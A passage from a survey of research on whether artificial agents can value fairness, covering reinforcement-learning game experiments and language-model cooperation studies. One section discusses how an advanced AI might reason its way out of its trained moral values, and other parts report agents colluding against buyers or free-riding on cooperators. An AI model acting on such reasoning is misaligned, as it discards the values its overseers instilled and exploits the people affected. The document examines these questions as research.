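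Dung's reply doesn't fully deal with the infants. They are disposed to cooperate as well as able to understand cooperation, and Railton's point is that this disposition helps them learn. That is the sort of link between motives and abilities that Dung says a critic needs. But the disposition is provisional, since children learn to withdraw trust from people who let them down, and A might similarly withdraw cooperation from people it no longer needs. Artificial agents may not need the disposition at all. A child has to keep her parents' goodwill to go on learning from them, but a language model can learn from billions of sentences without needing the goodwill of the people who wrote them.

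Railton expects humans to be "more valuable as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder", and thinks superintelligent machines should be able to see this, especially if they have grown up as our partners. This would give them an instrumental reason to treat us well, but only while we remained useful. In February 2026 the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* carried an essay with almost the opposite prediction, that a superintelligence that learns like a brain and is trained on reward would be a "ruthless sociopath". The essay discusses language models separately because they learn largely by imitation. The two predictions differ partly because Railton imagines a learner that starts out trusting and cooperative. Designers would have to build in this disposition or find training that produces it.

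### Thrasymachus's challenge to an AI

A system that acquires a concern for fairness might still reason its way to abandoning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the immoralist as someone who demands a good reason to keep to moral constraints and denies that anyone can give one. In a 2026 forum post, a philosopher argues that advanced AI systems could face a harsher form of this challenge than Glaucon did. Glaucon could only suspect that his upbringing served powerful people, whereas an AI system can know that a company deliberately shaped its values and that those values serve the company's interests.

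The system can't justify its values by appealing to them, because the challenge puts them in doubt. It needs evidence that the sceptic is wrong about morality, or a reason to be moral that doesn't come from morality. The philosopher doubts that any evidence would be enough, because a more intelligent system could always find a new objection. Designers could train the system to go on affirming morality without a justification, but it might notice that this disposition also serves the designers' interests. A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised a similar worry about itself when someone asked it to justify its values.

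Fear of punishment gives people a reason to be moral, but it wouldn't restrain a system too powerful to punish. The post therefore proposes a solution like Plato's, in which designers would make being moral necessary for the system's highest wellbeing, as the system itself judges it. Plato thought human souls already worked this way, but designers would have to make it true of the machine. They could try training the system's character, or adding stories to its training text about AI systems that find their own wellbeing in treating others well. The system wouldn't need to have any real wellbeing, only to judge its wellbeing in this way.

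For example, suppose A values each unit it takes at 1 and judges that exploiting B by taking 8 units, rather than 5, would lower A's own wellbeing by 4. Taking 8 is then worth 4 to A and taking 5 is worth 5, so A takes 5 even if B can never find out. But if A reconsiders and decides that the loss would be only 2, taking 8 is worth 6, and A exploits B.

One commenter on the post raised a version of this problem, arguing that a superintelligent system good at philosophy would probably come to judge its wellbeing correctly, whatever its designers had taught it, and that we don't know what it would conclude. The philosopher called this a great point but didn't think it removed the need to answer the sceptic.

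Another commenter doubted that developers could carry out the proposal, because current training rewards outcomes and imitation, and nobody knows how to teach a model to value one thing for the sake of another. The philosopher agreed that good methods don't exist yet, but suggested that developers might start with training text that explains moral behaviour in terms of the system's own welfare.

One commenter raised a deeper objection, that a well-designed system wouldn't need a reason to be moral. The commenter imagined an AI that cares about kindness and about people not suffering. When Thrasymachus asks why it cares, it says that it just does. Dung's point about goal preservation supports this reply because, judged by its present values, such an AI would lose something if it stopped caring.

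The philosopher answered that the reply works for an agent with one settled set of values, but language models may be more like people, who can want both to give their last $100 to charity and to spend it on a good dinner. An agent with both wishes has to decide which matters more, and Thrasymachus can then argue for the dinner. This is a fair point, but it also applies to the proposal. The post acknowledges that a system with little concern for its own welfare may keep to its values simply because no rival reasons appeal to it. If designers teach A to think about its own good so that it will be fair, they also give it a concern that Thrasymachus can appeal to when he argues against fairness.

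## Experiments with agents trained by reward

Argument alone hasn't settled whether a very capable system would come to value fairness. Small agents in simple games allow a more modest test, because researchers write the reward and know exactly what it contains. They can compare a version of A trained only on the units it takes with one trained with an added fairness term. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and their agents are far simpler than current AI systems. The experiments are still useful because a language model's training mixes so many influences that it's hard to say which of them made it fair.

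### Sellers that cooperate at their buyers' expense

An agent doesn't need a fairness term to learn restraint. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pricing programs compete in a simulated market, each with its own profit as its only reward. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every action, the program adjusts one entry:

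new Q = (1 − h) × old Q + h × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)

Here h is the learning rate, a number from 0 to 1, and γ is the discount factor. If A learned this way at the store over many fresh starts, with γ at 0.9 and B certain to notice, its entries would end up near 50 for taking 5 and 35 for taking 8. A could learn this without understanding why B fights, as long as it tried taking 8 often enough.

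The sellers settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. If one cut its price to win customers, the other lowered its own for a while, and then both gradually raised them again. Nobody had instructed the programs to do this, and they could not communicate. With three or four sellers, the effect was weaker but still substantial. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

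High prices alone wouldn't have shown that the sellers were cooperating. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs raised prices by limiting output. The programs limited output even more when they were short-sighted and couldn't remember past rounds, and so couldn't punish anyone. They may have failed to learn what was best for them. Fair behaviour needs the same scrutiny, since an agent may leave B's share alone only because it hasn't yet learned that taking more would increase its reward.

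The sellers resemble Socrates' gang of thieves, whose fairness to one another did not benefit outsiders. If a fair price is close to the competitive one, the sellers are jointly exploiting the buyers.

### A penalty for being ahead

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built the Fehr–Schmidt formula for inequity aversion into the reward of agents in two simple video games. In both games, five agents collect apples worth 1 each and can fine one another with a beam. In Cleanup, waste slowly builds up in the water supply until no apples grow, and an agent earns nothing while clearing the waste. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers.

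Each agent i receives

u_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0).

Here r_i is what agent i has just earned, N is the number of agents, and e is a running total of an agent's recent earnings, with older earnings gradually fading. The sums run over all the other agents. Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs from a single round, but in these games agents earn apples at different moments. Without the running total, an agent would count as ahead whenever it ate an apple just before its neighbour did.

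Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α at 5 and β at only 0.05. At the store, a single-round penalty deters exploitation only if β is above 0.5. A much smaller β can deter it when the penalty is based on a running total, because one unequal round is then penalized in later rounds too. Suppose the total keeps 97.5% of its value from one round to the next. If A takes 8 once and 5 from then on, A is 6 units ahead in the first round, 5.85 in the next, and so on. Ignoring discounting, the penalties add up to 0.05 × 6 / 0.025 = 12 units, four times what A gained. The βs in these experiments therefore aren't on the same scale as the ones economists estimate for people.

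Agents rewarded only for apples failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, the β penalty led the agents to cooperate if enough of them had it. It reduced an agent's reward when that agent got ahead by staying among the apples while others cleaned. The α penalty didn't help in Cleanup. In Harvest, the β penalty helped a little and the α penalty helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others when they got ahead by overharvesting.

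Hughes and colleagues think the penalties for inequality work partly because they arrive early. A selfish agent has to connect the apples it takes now with a shortage much later, which is hard to learn, whereas the penalty comes almost at once. They also ran versions in which the penalty came late and took the results as support for this explanation. If they are right, a designer who cared only about the size of the harvest would still have reason to add the penalty, because agents could learn restraint without having to foresee the shortage.

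The Harvest result is better evidence for deterrence than for fairness as an end. The four selfish agents held back because the fifth agent fined them. That agent had only the α penalty, which applied when it had less than the others but not when it had more. Fining the others reduced this penalty by making them poorer, whether or not it also saved any apples.

### Rewards modelled on moral theories

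In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi replaced an agent's own payoff with a moral score. They paired Q-learning agents for 10,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and repeated each pairing 100 times. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got 1. The agents remembered only both players' moves from the previous round.

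This table applies their reward formulas to each outcome, assuming that it repeats round after round.

| Agent | What it earns reward for | Both cooperate | It exploits the other | The other exploits it | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | its own payoff | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | the two payoffs added together | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap divided by the total | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
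| Kindness | cooperating (5 each time) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deontological | not defecting on a partner who has just cooperated (−5 if it does) | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A sixth agent's reward was half equality and half kindness.

The utilitarian, kind, deontological and mixed agents always cooperated with one another, and the selfish agent exploited all of them in every run. The rewards in the table largely explain why they kept cooperating with it. The utilitarian agent earns 5 when a partner exploits it and only 4 if it defects in return, because defecting lowers the total payoff. The kind agent earns 5 for cooperating with anyone. The deontological agent earns 0 whatever it does to a defector, so it has no incentive to defect in return.

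The equality agent protected itself by defecting against the selfish agent in every run. But its reward is just as high when both players defect as when both cooperate, and two equality agents defected on each other half the time. At the store, the same formula would give A a perfect score both for equal shares and for a contest that leaves each with 3. The equality agent also exploited its cooperative partners in 15–20% of runs, although its reward discouraged this. Tennant and colleagues traced this to incomplete training. With 50,000 rounds instead of 10,000, the agent learned to cooperate fully with these partners.

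The agent rewarded for both kindness and equality behaved like the kind agent until equality made up more than 80% of its reward, and like the equality agent above that, so mixing the two didn't produce an agent that was both generous and hard to exploit.

Selfish agents did less damage in other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, a selfish or equality agent exploited the more generous agents in 56–57% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator earns the highest reward, the selfish agent cooperated with these agents more than half the time. The fair agents' rewards stayed the same across games, but what a selfish partner could gain by exploiting them changed. Researchers have since used moral rewards of this kind to fine-tune language models.

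### Fair learners that can defend themselves

A fair agent can avoid both exploitation and mutual defection. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of learning a strategy. A selfish learner tries a small random change to its strategy and keeps the change if its own payoff rises. A "fairness-mediated team learner" doesn't check whether its own payoff rises. It keeps some changes because they raise the pair's total payoff and others because they narrow the gap between the two players' payoffs. The wider the gap, the more often it judges changes by the gap.

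In one game, each player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other 2. Two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs, but a selfish learner paired with a team learner did so in most runs, even if both started by always defecting. When payoffs are equal, the team learner tries to increase the total, so it begins to cooperate occasionally. If its partner takes advantage, the payoff gap widens, and the team learner adjusts its strategy to narrow it. It tends to find strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection, which make cooperation the most profitable response for a selfish partner.

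McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, and the rule that earned more became more common. If players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies, selfish learning won. With more than about 60, team learning replaced selfish learning, even if few players used team learning at the start. The exceptions were mainly games in which selfish learners already reached the highest possible total, though they sometimes divided it unequally.

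The team rule has to combine equality with the total payoff. A learner concerned only with equality got equal but low payoffs, and one concerned only with the total let its partner exploit it. A learner that combined fairness with its own payoff did about as well as a selfish one, so adding some fairness to a selfish agent will not always help.

Like Robert Frank's honest partner, the team learner does better for itself because it doesn't aim only at its own gain. But this advantage depends on partners who respond to what it does. If B could never find out what A took, a team learner in A's place would presumably still settle on 5, since the total is 10 either way and taking 8 would make the shares unequal. A selfish learner would take 8 and earn more, so competition between the two learning rules would favour the selfish one.

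McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program without knowing it was a program. One version was generous, and another was extortionate, taking most of the gains for itself. With either version, people would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. They cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program and 33% with the extortionate one, so those facing the extortionate program gave up money instead of rewarding an unfair partner. The difference disappeared when people knew beforehand that they were playing a computer.

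### Helping whoever is worst off

Equality can come from making everyone worse off, as it did when two equality agents defected on each other. Rawls's maximin rule avoids this by aiming to make the worst-off member of a group as well off as possible. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* turns the rule into a reward for its berry-gathering agents, called RAWL·E. Each receives its ordinary reward plus

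- 0.4 if its action makes the worst-off agent better off,
- −0.4 if it could have done so but did something else,
- 0 otherwise.

In one of the two test worlds, four agents each have their own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. The agents can't pick from each other's plots but can throw berries across. An ordinary learning agent, used for comparison, earns 1 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one to someone else, so it too gets some reward for cooperating. A RAWL·E agent earns only 0.8 for eating, so that the extra term in its reward doesn't by itself make its total higher. If its neighbour is the worst off and a berry would help, that term adds 0.4 for throwing the berry (0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9) and subtracts 0.4 for eating it (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4).

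Each society contained only one kind of agent. In the world with separate plots, the averages were as follows.

| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 means complete equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten by the agent that ate least | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of an episode, in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

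"Well-being" here means roughly how long an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. The worst-off agent gained a lot on this measure, but the difference in berries eaten could have been due to chance, and episodes lasted only slightly longer. Total well-being also rose, so equality didn't increase just because the richer agents became poorer.

These results don't settle how RAWL·E agents would fare among selfish ones. A selfish agent could keep every berry it found and accept the ones others threw. But the 0.4 bonus goes only to agents that help whoever is worst off, so the others would have less reason to throw berries to the selfish agent once it was richer than they were.

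### Raising the cost of helping

These studies mostly measure outcomes. In *Moral gridworlds* (2020), the philosopher Julia Haas proposed using small simulated worlds to study how an agent comes to value moral considerations. Her example is an agent that learns to trade off profit against fair dealing in a standard game from behavioural economics. She presented this as a theoretical proposal, in which the agent learns to value fairness to some degree instead of following a fairness rule written by its designers.

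Haas later worked on an experiment that tries to measure that degree. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, start from a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. If he stops when his date goes to work elsewhere, we think less of his motives than if he carries on. Another test is to make his shifts longer. Even a sincere volunteer will eventually give up, but he should tolerate longer shifts than someone who hardly cares about the charity. Psychologists measure animals' motivation in a similar way, for example by making a rat press a lever 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times for each reward until it quits.

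In the experiment, a tall agent and a short agent live among trees and shrubs that bear red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can pick and eat any of the fruit, but can't tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach fruit on the trees, can't tell trees from shrubs, and succeeds only 30% of the time when it tries to pick fruit from a shrub. So it needs help, and has to show the tall agent which fruit it wants by trying to pick it. An act of helping has three steps: the short agent tries to pick yellow fruit and fails, the tall agent picks that fruit and drops it, and the short agent picks it up and eats it.

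The tall agent doesn't need the short one for anything. Its reward is

r′ = r − β × max(R_tall − R_short, 0),

where r is the tall agent's food reward at that moment and each R is a running total that keeps 97.5% of its value from step to step. The tall agent therefore loses reward for being ahead but not for being behind. Mao and colleagues trained three versions, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The short agent cared only about its own food.

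A desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit made helping a greater sacrifice, because a tall agent that crossed it to help found nothing to eat on the way. The desert was 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 squares wide during training, and 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 in the tests. Every test width except 0 was therefore new to the agents, and the largest were wider than any they had met. During the tests, the agents could use their memory to adapt to what they found, but reward no longer changed them because training had ended.

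Mao and colleagues propose two conditions for judging that one agent acts more morally than another:

1. It keeps up morally relevant behaviour, such as helping, better as the cost rises.
2. It still responds sensibly to cost when the behaviour is morally neutral.

An agent might keep helping only because it doesn't respond to lost reward at all, and the neutral comparison tests for this. Similarly, a volunteer's continued work for a charity doesn't show special devotion to it if the volunteer never cuts back on anything, however pointless or expensive.

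The agents differed as the first condition predicts. Helping declined as the desert widened, but the agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with β = 0.5, and the agent with β = 0.25 stopped helping altogether once it required a sacrifice. Mao and colleagues didn't run the neutral comparison, so they say they can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. One way to run it would be to remove the short agent, so that crossing the desert helped nobody. They doubt that their agents would understand the change and behave differently.

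Counting acts of helping also misses another way to reduce inequality. A tall agent can lower its penalty for being ahead by eating less, without doing anything for the short one. An agent that stops helping but feeds itself gets the same count as one that stops helping and goes hungry, though only the first has lost its aversion to being ahead.

A more general problem is that the cost test measures the strength of a motive, and a purely instrumental motive can be strong. Suppose B is watching and A has a discount factor of 0.99. A would lose 2 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 198 units in present value from an endless contest, so a purely selfish A would turn down a single gain of 100 or even 190 to avoid one. An A that moderately valued fairness for its own sake might act unfairly for a smaller gain. The test can therefore reveal intrinsic fairness only where being fair brings no other benefit. The experiment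 by Mao and colleagues meets this condition, since the short agent can neither repay nor punish the tall one.

### Intrinsic reward and intrinsic fairness

Machine-learning researchers call terms like β times the gap "intrinsic reward" because they come from the agent's design rather than the task. We can't infer from the name whether the trained agent values fairness for its own sake.

The desert experiment gives some reason to doubt that an agent trained with a fairness reward is fair only to get that reward. The tall agents helped when reward could no longer change them, and helping brought them no food. Their helping was therefore independent of the other things their reward had favoured, which is part of what intrinsic fairness requires. Whether they had fairness as an end depends on exactly what they had learned.

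A weighted fairness term can also lose to a large enough gain. Take the simple formula without a running total, and suppose that A and B have 5 units each and that A can turn each unit it takes from B into k units for itself. If A takes one, it gains k and the gap between them grows by k + 1. A does better by leaving B's share alone only if k < β(k + 1), which means

k < β / (1 − β).

When β is 0.5, the limit is 1, the threshold for ordinary exploitation at the store. When β is 0.75, the limit is 3, so A would start taking B's steel if a better machine let A make four times as much from each tonne. B can therefore rely on A only while no such machine exists. A's fairness could still be intrinsic, since intrinsic fairness needn't be absolute.

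Raising β doesn't solve this. Once β reaches 1, no gain can outweigh the penalty, but above 1 the agent would rather destroy its own units than stay ahead. If A had 8 units and couldn't give any back, it would destroy 6 of them to match B's 2.

Another approach is to rank the goals, so that the agent first does as well as it can on fairness and uses its other goals only to choose among equally fair policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have developed agents that rank several values this way. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, prefer this to mixing everything into one reward, but object that a fixed ranking makes one consideration outweigh another in every situation. Someone who promised to meet a friend for dinner should break the promise to save a drowning child, but a child's welfare doesn't outweigh every promise. Similarly, an A that always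 ranked equal shares first would let a patient die rather than take one extra unit of medicine.

Knoks and Slavkovik apply metanormative theory, the study of what moral, prudential and other standards have in common, to agents trained by reward. They draw partly on a tradition that includes Parfit and Scanlon and treats reasons as basic. They argue that we can call an agent's behaviour moral only by reference to a separate reward function that represents morality. One example is a project that trained a Pac-Man program not to eat ghosts. The project's reward for "ethical" play mixed ordinary game points with penalties for eating ghosts, so in their view there was no principled basis for calling the result moral.

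By this standard, Tennant's agents are the easiest to assess, because most of their rewards contain only the moral score. The agents of Hughes, Mao and RAWL·E all learn from a sum. The objection still seems weaker against them than against the Pac-Man program, because their formulas state the fairness term separately and we can check how well a policy does on that term alone. A separate standard needn't be a good one, however, since a tall agent that picked nothing would never be ahead and would get a perfect score on the fairness term.

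In these experiments, calling an agent's behaviour "moral" can mean only that it meets the standard its designers wrote down. In another of Knoks and Slavkovik's examples, an agent doesn't know whether it should bake people a cake or kill them, and can ask before acting. In one of the possible situations, the "true ethical" reward for killing three people is 3, so killing them is morally right by the designers' standard. Knoks and Slavkovik find this moral theory very odd, but their analysis can only identify which standard the agent's behaviour meets, and someone still has to choose that standard.

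They also think that a policy can be only incidentally moral, as when A takes 5 just because B is always watching. Adding a fairness term makes fair behaviour less accidental, but the term is still a number, while the reason Parfit and Scanlon have in mind is B's hunger. Knoks and Slavkovik note that reasons come in different kinds, while a single reward signal allows an action to be good in only one way. A penalty of 0.4 could be for B's hunger, the unequal split or a broken agreement, and an agent could learn to respond to any of these, or to something that merely correlated with them in training.

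An agent that cooperates could also have learned only a habit. One of Tennant's kind agents chooses its actions from a table of eight numbers, one for each of its two actions in each of four situations. When it has finished learning, with a discount factor of 0.9, the number is 50 for cooperating and 45 for defecting in every situation, so the agent will keep cooperating even with a partner who always exploits it. Nothing in the table represents what cooperation does for anyone, although the behavior looks like steadfast principle.

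Psychologists distinguish habits from purposeful actions in animals by making the result of an action worthless. An animal that was acting for the result stops, while one acting from habit continues. A similar test for A would keep everything at the store the same but change what happens to the units that A leaves. If B has moved away and the units only rust, an A that cares about B's share has no reason to keep leaving 5. If B now gets her share through another door, such an A should start leaving it there. An agent that still leaves 5 units in the old place has learned where to stop taking, but may have learned nothing about B.

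## Experiments with language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of human text. Its developers then train it with rewards, partly for answers that people like. It can then explain Scanlon's test and work through a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not fairness affects its own choices. Its motives are therefore harder to establish than those of simpler agents.

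Suppose a language model plays A and takes 5. It might value fair shares, or it might have worked out that a contest would leave it worse off. Three other explanations hardly arise for simpler agents. The model may be imitating the answers people usually give. It may recognize a familiar test and give the answer that textbooks recommend or that it expects its examiners to want. Or it may be following instructions in its prompt. Each of these can produce selfish choices as well as fair ones, and several can operate at once.

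In most of these experiments, a model plays for points that exist only in the text it reads. The model can't exchange them for anything, and because its training is over, they don't strengthen or weaken its behaviour.

### Does reasoning make models less fair?

In 2025 two groups reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, cooperate less than other models. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, began with a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all to a group project, which doubles the contributions and splits them equally among the four. A player who contributes gets back only 50 points from their own contribution, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

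OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in only 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced contributions by 58%. Li and Shirado then compared models from four developers with and without built-in reasoning, running 100 trials of each game.

| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given away as dictator | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good |
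|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The reasoning version gave less in every comparison, but results varied at least as much between developers. Claude with reasoning cooperated in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning cooperated in only 3%.

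The dictator game is the most useful one for judging motive, as it was with people. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the other two games, but as dictator it gave away 28%, the same as the human average. A model that maximized only its own points would have given nothing. R1 may have cared slightly about its partner, but imitation explains the result just as well. Imitation could also explain why R1 was so much harsher in the prisoner's dilemma, where a rational player defects according to many textbooks.

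Li and Shirado gave the models no goal, so they weren't following an explicit instruction to be selfish or generous. It's harder to rule out that the models recognized the experiment, since every conversation began by telling the model it was participating in a study.

In a repeated version, groups of four played for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

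Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would spend tokens to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, and received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend a token to reward another player with 1 token or punish them by taking 3 away.

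Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and contributed 5 or fewer in 69% of its choices. But more reasoning didn't always reduce contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 at its highest, although the 12.6 figure comes from a single run.

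The models' explanations complicate the contrast between generous and selfish models. In one round, Llama explained that contributing all 20 tokens would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, a contributor gets back 1.6/7 of each token, or about 0.23, so someone who contributes 20 loses about 15 unless other players reward the contribution. Llama did mention possible rewards, but its main argument was selfish and mistaken. A model's explanation may not describe what caused its choice, but if this one did, better reasoning could make Llama less generous by correcting its arithmetic, without weakening any concern for the other players.

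The models also weren't copying how people play this game. The human players punished more often than they rewarded, by about five to three, while every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. The models may still have been imitating what people say about good behaviour, which is kinder than people's actual behaviour.

The contrast between reasoning models and others is partly out of date. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including versions of Google's Gemini 3, in four social dilemmas. When the models played a game once, with no means of enforcing cooperation, all six always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. But these models had instructions to pursue selfish goals, while Li and Shirado's did not. Newer models might be more selfish by default or better at following instructions. Running both prompts on the same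 models would help to show which.

### Cooperation that follows the prompt

Tewolde and colleagues added mechanisms to the games to find out what would make selfish players cooperate. Players could meet repeatedly, see a new partner's record, hand the decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, or sign contracts that moved payoffs between them.

In one of their games, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the players sign a contract that makes a lone defector transfer 2 to the other player. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

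Contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition worked much less well when models met a variety of partners. The models usually justified their decisions at least partly by self-interest, so these results are good evidence that language models can be fair instrumentally.

A model can refuse to cooperate without trying to exploit anyone. In a four-player Stag Hunt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), cooperation rose from 0% to 48.3% when players could send one another a single word. A purely selfish player has no reason to betray cooperators in this game, so the failures without communication probably reflected doubt about what the others would do.

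The effect of a goal written in a prompt can also be mistaken for an effect of the social setting. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested the theory that people cooperate most when they interact repeatedly and their groups also compete. Six copies of a small model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either as individuals or in two teams of three.

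| Who plays whom | Goal stated in the prompt | Qwen3 cooperated | Phi4 cooperated | Cogito cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals play everyone | highest personal score | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Teams play only their rivals | highest group score | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Teams play rivals and teammates | highest group and personal score | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 behaved as the theory predicts, but they would be expected to do the same if they were just following their instruction to maximize the group score. Under the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if both defect. A model following the instruction should therefore cooperate with teammates, and most of the extra cooperation did take place within teams.

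The two models also cooperated more in first rounds, when they didn't know who their opponent was. Obedience could explain this too. When teams played everyone, two of a player's five possible opponents were teammates, so cooperating had a 40% chance of helping its own team. Cogito didn't fit the pattern, and it also did worst on questions about the rules. A better-controlled experiment would keep the same goal in all three conditions.

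Other researchers tell models to follow a moral rule. In a Kantian equilibrium, each player considers a change in its behaviour on the assumption that everyone else will change theirs in proportion. The name refers to Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. Suppose two agents share a computer, and each job is worth 12 minus the total number of jobs. If each agent chooses the best number of jobs for itself given the other's choice, each runs 4 and earns 16. If each chooses the number that would be best if both ran that many, each runs 3 and earns 18.

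In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Samoylenko compares payoff-maximizing agents with agents given Kantian prompts in a game about shared computing resources. Language models could reproduce the Kantian reasoning, but the results depended on how the prompt described the Kantian agent, and weaker models sometimes appeared to do better.

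*The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) explains that the theory's predictions can change when someone measures the same actions differently. Suppose A and B each have a quota of 6 jobs, and A runs 4 while B runs 2. If both cut their jobs by 10%, A gives up 0.4 and B gives up 0.2. If both instead increase their unused quota by 10%, A gives up 0.2 and B gives up 0.4. So the rule "everyone should do the same" doesn't determine who should give up more.

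A Kantian agent may not care about anyone else. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) points out that each player in a Kantian equilibrium maximizes its own payoff, and that in social dilemmas this can look exactly like acting for the benefit of others. An observer who sees only cooperation can't tell the two apart. They can differ at the unwatched store, where B can't take 8, so a Kantian A has no reason to ask what would happen if B took 8 too.

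### Chances to cheat in business

Players of abstract games aren't told what the points are for. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) retells two of these games as business stories in which the profitable choice is plainly wrong. Partners in a joint venture can hide earnings they have agreed to pool, and makers of a household cleaner can use a cheap but harmful formula. In a third story, two AI companies can train their models on data that violates users' privacy. If only one does, it wins 75% of new users instead of half. If both do, the resulting scandal shrinks the market.

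The nine models had no explicit goal. Each played against one partner that always cooperated and another that always defected. In some versions, the simulation ended early if the model earned too little. The table gives average cooperation for six of the models.

| Model | Neutral game | Business stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
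| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

All nine models cooperated more in the stories than in the neutral version. Payoffs alone don't easily explain this, since personal gain conflicted with cooperation in both versions. GPT-4o cooperated even when doing so threatened its survival in the game. In rounds where it was at risk, it earned enough to continue 100% of the time in the neutral version but only 54% of the time in the stories.

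However, the increase doesn't establish a concern for fair shares. In the privacy and cleaner stories, the ethical choice mainly protects customers and the environment, while the business partner is a rival. The averages also count defecting against a partner that cheats as immoral. A model that copied its partner's last move would score about 50%, close to Claude and o3-mini. The partner that always cooperates is the best test of exploitation, because the model loses nothing by cheating it. The moral of the story is also so obvious that a model may pick the ethical option because it is the expected answer.

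### Training a model on moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) changed a language model's training instead of its prompt. They adapted the moral rewards from their work with simple agents to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower task. The model played a prisoner's dilemma that gave each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the other got 0. The model's usual opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move. Different copies of the model learned from the selfish, utilitarian or deontological reward. The deontological penalty for defecting against a player who had just cooperated was now 3 instead of 5. A fourth, mixed reward added this penalty to the model's own payoff.

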